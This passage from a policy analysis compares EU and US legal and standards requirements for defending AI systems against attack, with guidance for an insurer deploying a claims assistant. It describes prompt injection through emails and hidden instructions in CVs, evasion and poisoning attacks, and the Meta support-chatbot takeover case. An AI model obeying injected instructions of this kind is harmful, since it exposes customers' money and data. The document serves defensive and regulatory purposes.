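The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because standards and national authorities were late. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards but, as CERRE explains, the legislators chose fixed dates. Article 15(5) will therefore bind providers from those dates, whether or not a harmonised standard for complying with it is available.

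| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; reworded in July 2026 |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
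| Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Safeguards against sexual images made without consent and child abuse material (Article 5) | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Resistance to attack (Article 15), use and monitoring (Article 26), change of role (Article 25) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for products |

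Article 73, on incident reporting, does not yet cover any systems, because the rules that define a high-risk system have not started to apply. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore give the two later dates for incident reporting too. Some copies of the Act still give 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, because the amendments did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it.

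A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one device in July 2028, it can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting Article 15(5). However, high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were already on the market.

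The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material. A provider whose system was not built for this can still break the law if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. An explanatory recital, which is not binding, adds that safeguards should account for users' foreseeable attempts to get around them, and should demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider of an image generator therefore already has to consider hostile users, even if its system is not high-risk.

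### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and must meet the remaining requirements from 11 December 2027. Some products, such as a camera with built-in face recognition, fall under both this Act and the AI Act.

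To avoid duplication, the law treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them, if the system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. Regulation 2026/1744 copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) without changing how the two laws interact.

The essential requirements cover general product security, such as access control, updates and a small attack surface, but do not list evasion or poisoning. A recital of the AI Act states that the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider both, but a manufacturer that left them out could still produce a declaration that looked complete. A regulator would have to read the camera's risk assessment to learn whether it covered a person wearing specially printed glasses.

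The Cyber Resilience Act is also stricter than the AI Act in requiring manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the risk assessment makes that requirement applicable. Prompt injection is a known weakness with no complete fix, so the requirement, read strictly, would keep many products containing a language model off the market. Regulators are more likely to accept products in which injection can do little damage, though the text is unclear on this.

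### If the claims assistant is not high-risk

The assistant that pays for broken skylights is probably not a high-risk system. Annex III does not list property claims, and it mentions insurance only for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health cover. The assistant's ability to act on its own doesn't change this, because the European Commission treats AI agents like any other AI system under the Act.

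Articles 15, 25, 26 and 73 then impose nothing on the insurer. It must support its staff's knowledge of AI, and since August 2026 it has had to design the assistant so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The language-model company must provide documentation to firms that build on its model, including the insurer. None of these duties requires anyone to stop a malicious email from reaching the payment function. The insurer is in a large group, since an estimate made when the Commission was preparing the Act was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it.

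Other EU laws fill much of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation requires both the insurer and any company that processes data on its behalf to secure personal data to a level appropriate to the risk, so the policyholder's file is protected whatever the AI Act's classification. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, also covers the payments. It requires financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, test those behind important functions at least once a year, report major incidents and put security terms in their contracts with technology suppliers.

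Neither law was written with machine learning in mind, and an insurer could run its yearly tests without trying any prompt injections. A regulator could reasonably object, because the attack is now so widely known. A retailer with a similar assistant for refunds would have the data-protection duty but not the financial one, so its customers' files would have stronger legal protection than its money.

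### The United States

No US federal statute imposes a general duty to defend AI models against attack. The nearest equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, has long used it against companies with poor data security.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that this test could cover weak cybersecurity, in a case against the hotel group Wyndham, whose systems hackers had entered three times. The test resembles Calabresi's comparison of costs, but it usefully starts from harm to consumers. A company that left its assistant's permissions wide to save a small expense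 would therefore find it hard to justify that choice.

"Reasonable security" is flexible enough to cover attacks on models, but it gives developers little guidance on what defences to build. The FTC usually acts case by case, after something has gone wrong. In 2018, another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing. An FTC order to make a model "reasonably resistant to attack" could face the same objection.

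Deception is simpler to prove because the FTC need not decide how much resistance to attack would have been reasonable. A company that advertises its agent as immune to prompt injection, when it is not, has made a false claim. This gives vendors an incentive to promise less, which doesn't necessarily make their products safer.

Two state laws, like Article 55, address catastrophic risks from the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of these models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, including how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It has a 72-hour reporting deadline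 and is due to take effect in January 2027.

Ordinary data-security laws, at the other extreme, apply whether or not a company uses AI. New York's SHIELD Act requires any business that holds private information about the state's residents to maintain reasonable safeguards. Insurers have more specific rules, partly because federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states. An insurer licensed in New York must follow the financial regulator's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, which requires risk assessments, restricted access to personal information and, for most firms, yearly penetration tests. In October 2024 the regulator published guidance on applying these rules to risks from AI, but stressed that it was adding no new requirements. A New York insurer would therefore have a more definite duty to protect the claims assistant as a computer system with access to customer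 files than as an AI model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, without changing the legal definition. The accord is therefore not limited to hypothetical machines more capable than people.

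The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors might be expected to check.

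The six companies include the suppliers of some of the most widely used models, so good controls there could benefit many deployers. But the Accord places no duty on an insurer or a hospital that uses those models, or on developers that did not sign, such as the Chinese companies behind many open-weight models. It also creates no statutory penalty. The FTC might bring a deception claim against a signatory that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, but that use of the law is untested. An audit of internal controls establishes whether a company follows its own procedures, but it does not measure how often attacks on the company's model succeed.

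### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices already have binding security duties in the United States and Europe. The US rules are more concrete. Since March 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new applications to market devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, a list of the device's software components, and evidence of processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of its cybersecurity. The manufacturer must also supply updates and patches.

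The statute does not mention attacks on machine learning. The FDA partly filled this gap in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which lists data poisoning, model evasion and model theft among the threats a manufacturer should address. Guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because they need the agency's permission to sell most devices of this kind. The word "patch" is again hard to apply to an X-ray classifier, since fixing a weakness to evasion attacks may mean retraining the model, and someone must then recheck its medical accuracy.

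In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also specify the security measures that the device needs from its surroundings, such as a hospital's network. From August 2028, Article 15 of the AI Act will also require high-risk devices to have measures against the attacks it names. This may add less than it appears to, because Regulation 2026/1744 lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

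### Vehicles

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling a car in the EU, and since July 2024 it has covered all new vehicles there. The manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risk throughout the vehicle's life. For each vehicle type, it must assess the risks, put proportionate protections in place and test that they work. After sale, it must monitor for attacks, respond to them and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority can refuse approval if the manufacturer falls short. Of the rules now in force, this regulation comes closest to requiring the five actions named in Article 15(5).

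Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to cars. The EU intends to add matching requirements later to the laws that govern vehicles and certain other products. The United States has no binding equivalent of Regulation No. 155. Its road-safety agency publishes voluntary advice on cybersecurity and can order the recall of vehicles with a safety defect, but only after somebody has found the defect. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely.

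Regulation No. 155 dates from 2020, and its annex of threats deals mainly with servers, communication channels, software updates and the vehicle's data and code. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign to fool a car's camera touches none of these. The regulation's general duty to assess risks is broad enough to cover this attack, especially if the car brakes according to what its camera recognises, but a manufacturer working only from the annex could easily miss it.

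## What do published security standards ask, and of whom?

Article 15(5) of the AI Act calls for "appropriate" technical solutions, and US law for "reasonable" security. Both terms are too general for an engineer to know what to build or how to test it, so the detail has to come from technical standards. The main completed standard in Europe is EN 304 223. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It is voluntary and is not a harmonised standard.

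### From a British code to a European standard

ETSI's standard began as British policy. In 2024 the UK government consulted worldwide on a voluntary Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, lists that code as one basis for the standard, along with guidelines on secure AI development from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI issued a first version as a technical specification in April 2025 and made it a full European Standard eight months later. The standard's definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code". According to techUK, the British government planned to revise its code to match the standard.

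ETSI divides the supply chain into five roles, including developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who embed it in their infrastructure or maintain it. A contractor who does this for a client is also a system operator. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. The insurer with the claims assistant is a developer, a system operator and a data custodian.

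The remaining role, "affected entities", seems intended for people like the policyholder who never wrote to the assistant, but its definition is garbled. It covers individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems", so read literally, it would exclude her once her file had leaked. The only provision that mentions affected entities recommends that developers and operators support them during and after an incident.

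### What a firm can skip

ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement, which a firm has to meet to claim conformity, and "should" for a recommendation. A firm could therefore ignore every "should" and still conform. The standard has 13 principles, divided into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 only a "should", but the proportions vary widely between principles.

| Phase | Principle | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
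|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
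| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Testing and monitoring produce most of the evidence that a defence works, but ETSI's standard sets only three requirements for the two combined, and makes seven recommendations. For example, it requires operators to log what the system and its users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs, so an operator could meet that part of the standard without reading any of them.

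The division of work between firms is also less clear than the list of roles suggests. Eleven of the 13 principles list both developers and system operators as primarily responsible. The principle on documentation lists only developers, and the one on communication lists nobody. Some individual provisions assign a duty to one party, but many others begin "Developers and System Operators shall", which each firm can read as an instruction to the other.

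### Requirements without a measure

Provision 5.1.2-2, the closest to Article 15(5), requires developers and operators to design and implement systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI doesn't specify how well a system must resist attacks to meet this requirement. No system could conform if it had to stop every attack, since no known defence does that, but nearly every system would conform if it only had to stop some. A company whose assistant obeys one injected email in twenty and a company whose assistant obeys half of them could both declare that they meet the provision, and an assessor would have no threshold for disputing either claim.

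CEN's guidance for standards committees, *European Standards and conformity assessment*, distinguishes detailed requirements, such as "at least 300 h watertight", from general ones, such as "safe". The requirement to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is much closer to the general kind.

ETSI publicly claims more for the standard than its text supports. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) quotes Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, as saying that the work lets organisations have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design. Provision 5.1.3-4 of the standard is a better guide for buyers. It states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after firms apply controls.

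The standard is firmer on measures that an assessor can check directly. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release, so that customers can check that nobody has altered the files. They must record where public training data came from, because poisoning is often discovered only after training, if at all. Developers that let customers query a model must apply controls against attacks made through those queries, and ETSI gives rate limits as an example. Such a limit would have slowed the researchers who copied a credit-risk model in ten minutes. These requirements concern what a firm does, and none sets a level of resistance that the finished system must reach.

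### Cost, permissions and risk tolerance

Under provision 5.1.3-1.3, operators choose their controls by weighing several considerations, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Weighing cost is sensible, since no firm can buy every defence. The problem is that operators apply their own risk tolerance even when a control mainly protects other people. Narrowing the claims assistant's permissions, for example, mostly benefits policyholders, so an insurer that applied only this provision could record the risk and leave the permissions broad.

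Another provision, 5.1.2-6, partly blocks that move. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data, developers and operators must grant it permissions "only ... as required for functionality" and assess the risk of each. The provision does not mention cost. An assistant that answers one customer's email does not need every customer's file, so an insurer that gave it access to them all would have trouble claiming to conform. This is more specific than anything Article 26 of the AI Act requires of a deployer. The provision is less effective for payments, because the assistant does need to make them and the standard does not specify whether a daily limit is part of the permission.

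### Passing on what nobody can fix

Provision 5.1.3-2 applies most obviously to prompt injection. It requires developers who cannot resolve a threat to tell the system operators, so that the operators can plan for it. The operators must then tell the end-users. ETSI also recommends that the warnings describe the risk and its possible effects in detail and suggest what to do.

The developer's warning to the operator is useful because the language-model company cannot eliminate prompt injection, but an insurer that knows about it can limit the damage. The operator's warning to end-users achieves less. Claims staff can act on it, but a customer can do little except keep sensitive details out of emails, and a dishonest customer receives the same warning. The policyholder who never wrote in is not an end-user, so nobody has to tell her anything. A developer that has given the warning may also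 treat its work as finished, although ETSI requires it to have contingency plans for risks that it cannot remove with an update.

### Two rounds of testing

Developers have to test whatever they release "as part of a security assessment process". Operators have to test before deployment, with the developer's support, and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. As an operator, the insurer therefore has its own duty to test and cannot rely on the model supplier's word alone.

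ETSI recommends but does not require the conditions that would make these tests informative. Firms "should" use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers "should" share their findings with operators and test a major update as if it were a new model. An insurer that operates a model could therefore be required to repeat evaluations whose results it has never seen. The standard does not specify how strong the attacker in the test should be or how many attempts to make, so a developer could meet the wording with a few hours of testing by its own staff. In December 2025, techUK described ETSI's companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, as still in development.

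### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

Providers of high-risk AI systems will need a standard tied more closely to the law. CEN and CENELEC hope their draft, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026), will become the harmonised standard for Article 15(5). Firms whose systems are not high-risk can also use it.

The draft prescribes an order of work, whereas ETSI lists good practices by phase. A provider first establishes the circumstances in which the system will operate and the assets that need protection. It then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The recruiter's system that scores CVs, for example, is high-risk because it concerns employment. The relevant circumstance is that strangers write the CVs. The vulnerability is that the model may follow instructions in them, and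 the threat is a candidate who hides such instructions. The provider would judge how likely and how harmful such an attack is, choose measures, attack the system to test them, and record each step.

This order forces a provider to state the threats it expects before it reports its test results. The weakness is that each step depends on the one before. A provider that doesn't think of hidden text when it lists threats will not test for it, and its documents will still look consistent.

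The clause on measures follows Article 15(5) almost word for word. It has 25 passages, one for each of the Act's five verbs under each of the five items on the Act's list. Threats related to generative AI, including language models, share a single subclause of roughly a page, which is very little for the systems where prompt injection matters most.

The definitions settle some doubts about the Act's wording. CEN and CENELEC define "control" as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of attacks over time, so narrow permissions and payment limits clearly count. They also define direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act never names. But their definition of "adversarial example" covers only an input with a "small perturbation". The wigs people used to get past ID.me's face check would hardly fit, though they would come under the draft's broader definition of model evasion.

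### Room for alternatives

CEN and CENELEC accept that some risk will remain. They also let a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, as long as the provider justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

It is hard for a standard to avoid allowing some alternatives to the measures it requires. A method that works on a small image classifier may be unusable on a language model with billions of weights, and a rigid standard would either ban the language model or demand something pointless. But the provider decides whether an alternative is justified, and a regulator might not read a weak justification for years. The allowance would be safer if the alternative had to pass the same test as the measure it replaced, but the public cannot freely read the clauses that determine whether it does.

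### The clauses behind the paywall

In the scope of the draft, CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. The clauses that matter most for that promise are 9.3 on risk acceptance, 11.5.4 on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and 11.9 on acceptance criteria. The assumptions about knowledge can decide the result of a test, because a model that resists an attacker unfamiliar with its defence may fail against one who has studied it.

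The free sample gives only the titles of these three clauses. It ends on page 13, among the definitions, while the contents list shows pages up to 55. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's catalogue entry for the draft, lists the full text from 149.80 euros. A company can easily pay that, but a policyholder should not have to pay to find out how much resistance to attack the law is likely to accept.

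According to the contents list, the clause on acceptance criteria begins on page 39, as do the clauses on model exploitation, red-team testing (in which testers act as attackers) and general documentation, so it can fill only part of a page. That is enough space to tell providers to set and justify their own criteria, but hardly enough for figures that differ by attack and type of system.

Access to standards has become a political issue. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026) reports that in October 2026, following rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, the European Commission proposed registers to make standards that support EU law easier to obtain. Parliament and Council must still approve the proposal. In November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, asked the Commission for more openness about how standards bodies develop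 AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman found no maladministration in the inquiry behind that request, to which European Commission (2026) is the official reply.

### Where the draft stands

The public enquiry on prEN 18282 closed in mid-July 2026. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the outcome. LSD's *Artificial intelligence*, the Lithuanian standards body's entry for the draft, lists a formal vote as the next stage. However, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that AI standards with a positive enquiry could skip this vote, in which case the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. It is unclear whether the decision covers this draft. If it does, an objection to the acceptance criteria might change nothing until after the first version had taken effect.

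The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after a standard is published, the Commission reviews its substance and cites it in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the Act. One AI standard has reached that stage, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, identifies as EN 18286, on quality management systems. It supports Article 17 of the Act and gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15(5).

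EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long citation takes. Its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*, and the Commission announced its citation a little over four months later, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. For prEN 18282, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gave a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. If citation followed four months later, it would come in May, well before Article 15(5) starts to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 December 2027. But the same entry shows that the enquiry began more than eight months late. Another delay of that length would push citation past the December date, and providers would be subject to the duty without a harmonised standard for it.

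### Why a harmonised standard cannot choose the tester

Even a complete prEN 18282 would, by design, leave open who assesses conformity. Under what CEN calls the neutrality principle, a standard must allow the manufacturer or supplier (the first party), the user or purchaser (the second party), or an independent body (the third party) to assess conformity using the same text.

Under CENELEC's drafting rules, a harmonised standard may not impose requirements on particular economic operators or between them, for example by prescribing a firm's competence or resources instead of the properties of its product. It also may not require assessment by any one of the three parties. Committees complete ETSI's *Common checklist for ESOs*, a form shared by the European standards organisations, before a draft goes out for enquiry and again before a formal vote. CEN concedes that several past standards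 included such rules, mainly because committees misunderstood the policy.

For the recruiter's system, a harmonised standard could therefore require a test with hidden instructions in CVs and describe what the attacker knows. It could not require an outside laboratory to run the test, or the language-model company to give its own results to the provider. Many provisions in ETSI's EN 304 223 assign tasks to developers and operators by name, which this rule forbids.

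The rule has some merit. Deciding which firm should bear a cost is a political choice, and committees in which industry is heavily represented are poorly suited to making it. The rule also prevents testing companies from writing themselves into a standard. It suits a product whose test gives the same result whoever performs it. For example, a watch that stays watertight for 300 hours in the manufacturer's tank should do the same in anyone else's.

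The result of a test of resistance to attack depends on the skill and persistence of the people attacking. A developer's own staff may try only the attacks they trained the model to resist, and they have little incentive to find a flaw shortly before release. A standard can partly correct for this by specifying the testers' knowledge, time and number of attempts, but it cannot specify how inventive they are.

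The law therefore determines who tests a system, and it lets providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves. Article 25 of the AI Act, not a standard, requires a model's supplier to give the provider information and technical access. CEN makes an exception to its rule and lets a standard cover conformity assessment if a request made under EU law asks for this and CEN's technical board agrees. The Commission could use this exception to ask for independent attack tests, though changing the Act would be more transparent and would also bind providers that don't follow the standard.

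### NIST's voluntary work

In the United States, NIST is producing several complementary documents, none of which binds private companies. Its taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives each kind of attack an identifier that other documents can use to show which attack a defence addresses.

NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to AI. It covers both protecting AI systems and using AI for defence. The National Law Review reports that NIST released the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, with an initial public draft to follow. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, records the discussion at a January meeting held to inform the next draft.

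Although the Profile is voluntary, Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat it as a benchmark of diligence. That would matter in a country whose law mainly requires "reasonable" security, but a list of outcomes is more useful for showing that a firm did nothing than that it did too little.

The most concrete American work is a set of control overlays from NIST, whose SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, such as access limits and event logging. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* covers five uses: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, single agents, teams of agents, and security controls for developers. NIST removed "AI" from the project's name on 20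 October 2026 to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

So far the overlays exist mainly as an outline. NIST (2026), a January discussion draft on predictive AI, sets out eleven example controls and lists many more for possible inclusion. It assumes that an organisation already has an ordinary security programme suited to systems of moderate importance. All eleven examples add explanation to a control, and one also recommends when to scan for vulnerabilities (at deployment, after significant changes and at intervals), but none changes a control's wording.

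One of the examples is the closest any of these texts comes to a pass mark. Under the control on quality metrics, which can include benchmarks for resilience against known attacks, an organisation is not expected to deploy a model that misses its "organization-defined quality metrics". This sets a condition for release, which ETSI's standard lacks, but the organisation chooses the threshold. One firm might require fewer than one successful attack in a thousand and another fewer than one in five. Still, a firm that writes its figure down in advance will find it harder to explain away a failure.

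The outline also shows how easily guidance can miss newer attacks. One of its two scenarios is a system that screens CVs. To detect unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking inputs for system-level commands, the way firms check for SQL injection. This could catch a command aimed at the database but would miss a plain English sentence asking for an interview, the case David C had in mind when he warned against the comparison with SQL injection. NIST plans a separate volume on generative AI, where the problem belongs, but a recruiter whose "predictive" tool contains a language model could easily follow the wrong volume.

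NIST had hoped to issue the first two volumes for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. It planned to finish all volumes in 2027, if resources allowed. Its project page, updated on 20 October, lists nothing newer than the January outline.

### The ISO/IEC documents

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on security and robustness separately. ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC still cited it as a draft international standard and used its definition of data poisoning. Such guidance can help a firm list threats, but it does not give an assessor requirements to check.

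ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks to both accidental changes and attacks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys methods of assessment. The second, from 2023, is a standard on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves across a whole range of inputs. It helps engineers choose and apply such a method, but leaves others to decide how large a range is enough for an X-ray classifier or a car's camera.

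### Who has to do what

The published requirements of these texts include no attack success rate. Only the draft for Article 15(5) has a clause headed "Acceptance criteria", and its content is not freely available.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who should do what | Where it stops short of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223, built on the UK code | Adopted December 2025; voluntary | Developers test before release and report threats they cannot resolve; operators test before deployment, limit permissions and keep logs | "Withstand" has no measure, and operators may weigh cost against their own risk tolerance |
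| prEN 18282 | Draft; enquiry closed July 2026, publication planned for January 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems assess circumstances and risks, choose measures, test and document | The acceptance criteria are behind a paywall, and providers may justify alternative measures |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Published 2025 | Nobody; it names and classifies attacks and defences | It contains no requirements |
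| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Organisations that use AI manage its security risks | It is organised by general outcomes |
| NIST control overlays | Outline of January 2026; completion planned for 2027 | Organisations that use AI adapt their existing controls; developers get a separate volume | Each organisation sets its own quality metrics |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Still a draft in May 2026 | Organisations address threats to their AI systems | It is guidance only |
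| ISO/IEC 24029 | Parts from 2021 and 2023 | Whoever assesses a neural network chooses and applies a suitable method | The assessor decides which property to prove and over what range |

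## What should a deployer do before, during and after an attack?

The published standards list many tasks for a deployer but set no threshold for adequate defence, so the insurer with the claims assistant has to judge how much is enough. Most of the work comes before any attack, because the insurer can't set up payment limits, logs or a manual claims process while it is losing money. It can do much of this work alone. For each step, the table lists what the insurer needs from the language-model company and how it might discover that the step had failed.

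| Step | What the insurer needs from the developer | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Write a threat model | A list of known weaknesses and unsuitable uses | An attack comes by a route that nobody wrote down |
| Question the supplier | Written answers before signing | The insurer learns of a flaw from the news |
| Cut permissions | Agent software that can enforce limits for each task | Logs show the assistant opening files unrelated to the claim |
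| Test the whole system | Permission to attack it, and the developer's own results | A simple attack works in the first week of use |
| Prepare a fallback | Notice before withdrawing a model | Claims stop when the model does |
| Notice the attack | Warnings about attacks on other customers | A customer or journalist notices first |
| Contain it | An emergency contact, and a fast way to cancel access keys | Payments continue after staff think they have stopped them |
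| Trace what happened | The exact model version and the developer's records | Staff cannot explain a payment |
| Restore a known good state | Access to the earlier model version | The same attack works again |
| Tell those concerned | Facts about the cause | A policyholder hears about the leak from a stranger |
| Test again | An account of what the fix changed | Honest claims start to fail, or a variant of the attack succeeds |

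### Before an attack

A threat model for the claims assistant should describe at least two attackers. One is a dishonest policyholder who knows what a genuine claim looks like and wants a single payment. The other is a stranger who can send thousands of emails and wants customer files to sell. An alarm that counts suspicious emails could catch the stranger but would probably miss the policyholder. The insurer should also list every way outsiders' text can reach the model, including emails, attached bills and customer files. The customer files are the easiest to forget, but they may contain notes that staff pasted from earlier emails.

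The insurer should then ask its supplier which attacks the developer has tested, whether the testers knew the model's defences, how long the current version will stay available, which records the developer keeps, and whom to call outside office hours. It should also get written permission to attack its own assistant. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from the Stanford HAI institute, reports that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, and an insurer's tests could breach similar terms. A small insurer may get few answers, but it can still design the system as if the model would obey any instruction in an email, which is roughly what David C advises.

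An attack on Meta in 2026 shows why limits on an assistant belong in ordinary software outside the model. In March, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help Instagram users regain access to locked accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), attackers used the recovery system to take over 20,225 accounts between 17 April and 31 May. Because of a bug elsewhere in the code, the system did not check that the email address belonged to the account, so it sent password-reset links to strangers. The attackers could not take over accounts with two-factor login, which requires proof of identity in addition to the password. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* adds that Meta calls its figure an upper bound, since some requests may have come from the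 real owners.

Meta's lawyer wrote that the tool itself had "functioned as intended". Security experts in a Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), said attackers had talked the chatbot into misusing its powers, and one blamed "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The two accounts differ on whether anyone deceived the model, but in either case conventional code should have refused the address, whatever the assistant requested. For the insurer, such code can compare the bank account on a claim with the one on the policy and send any mismatch to staff.

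Suppose the insurer also caps the assistant's payments at 5,000 euros a day. Forty forged claims of 500 euros would take at least four days to go through. But the insurer could still lose up to 5,000 euros for every day that nobody notices the attack. Over the 44 days of the Meta attack, the loss could reach 220,000 euros, so a cap is much less useful without an alarm.

The Meta case is also a reason to test the whole system. If the assistant worked as intended, a test of the assistant alone would have found nothing wrong. The insurer can build a copy of its system with fictitious customers and a payment function that moves no money, then send test emails through the same mail filter as real customers' emails. It should score what the system does rather than what the model writes, because the model can write a refusal while the payment still goes through. Some tools are free, including Garak,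 Nvidia's open-source scanner for vulnerabilities in language models, and OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can see and do (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A scanner like Garak might not find a missing check in the payment software.

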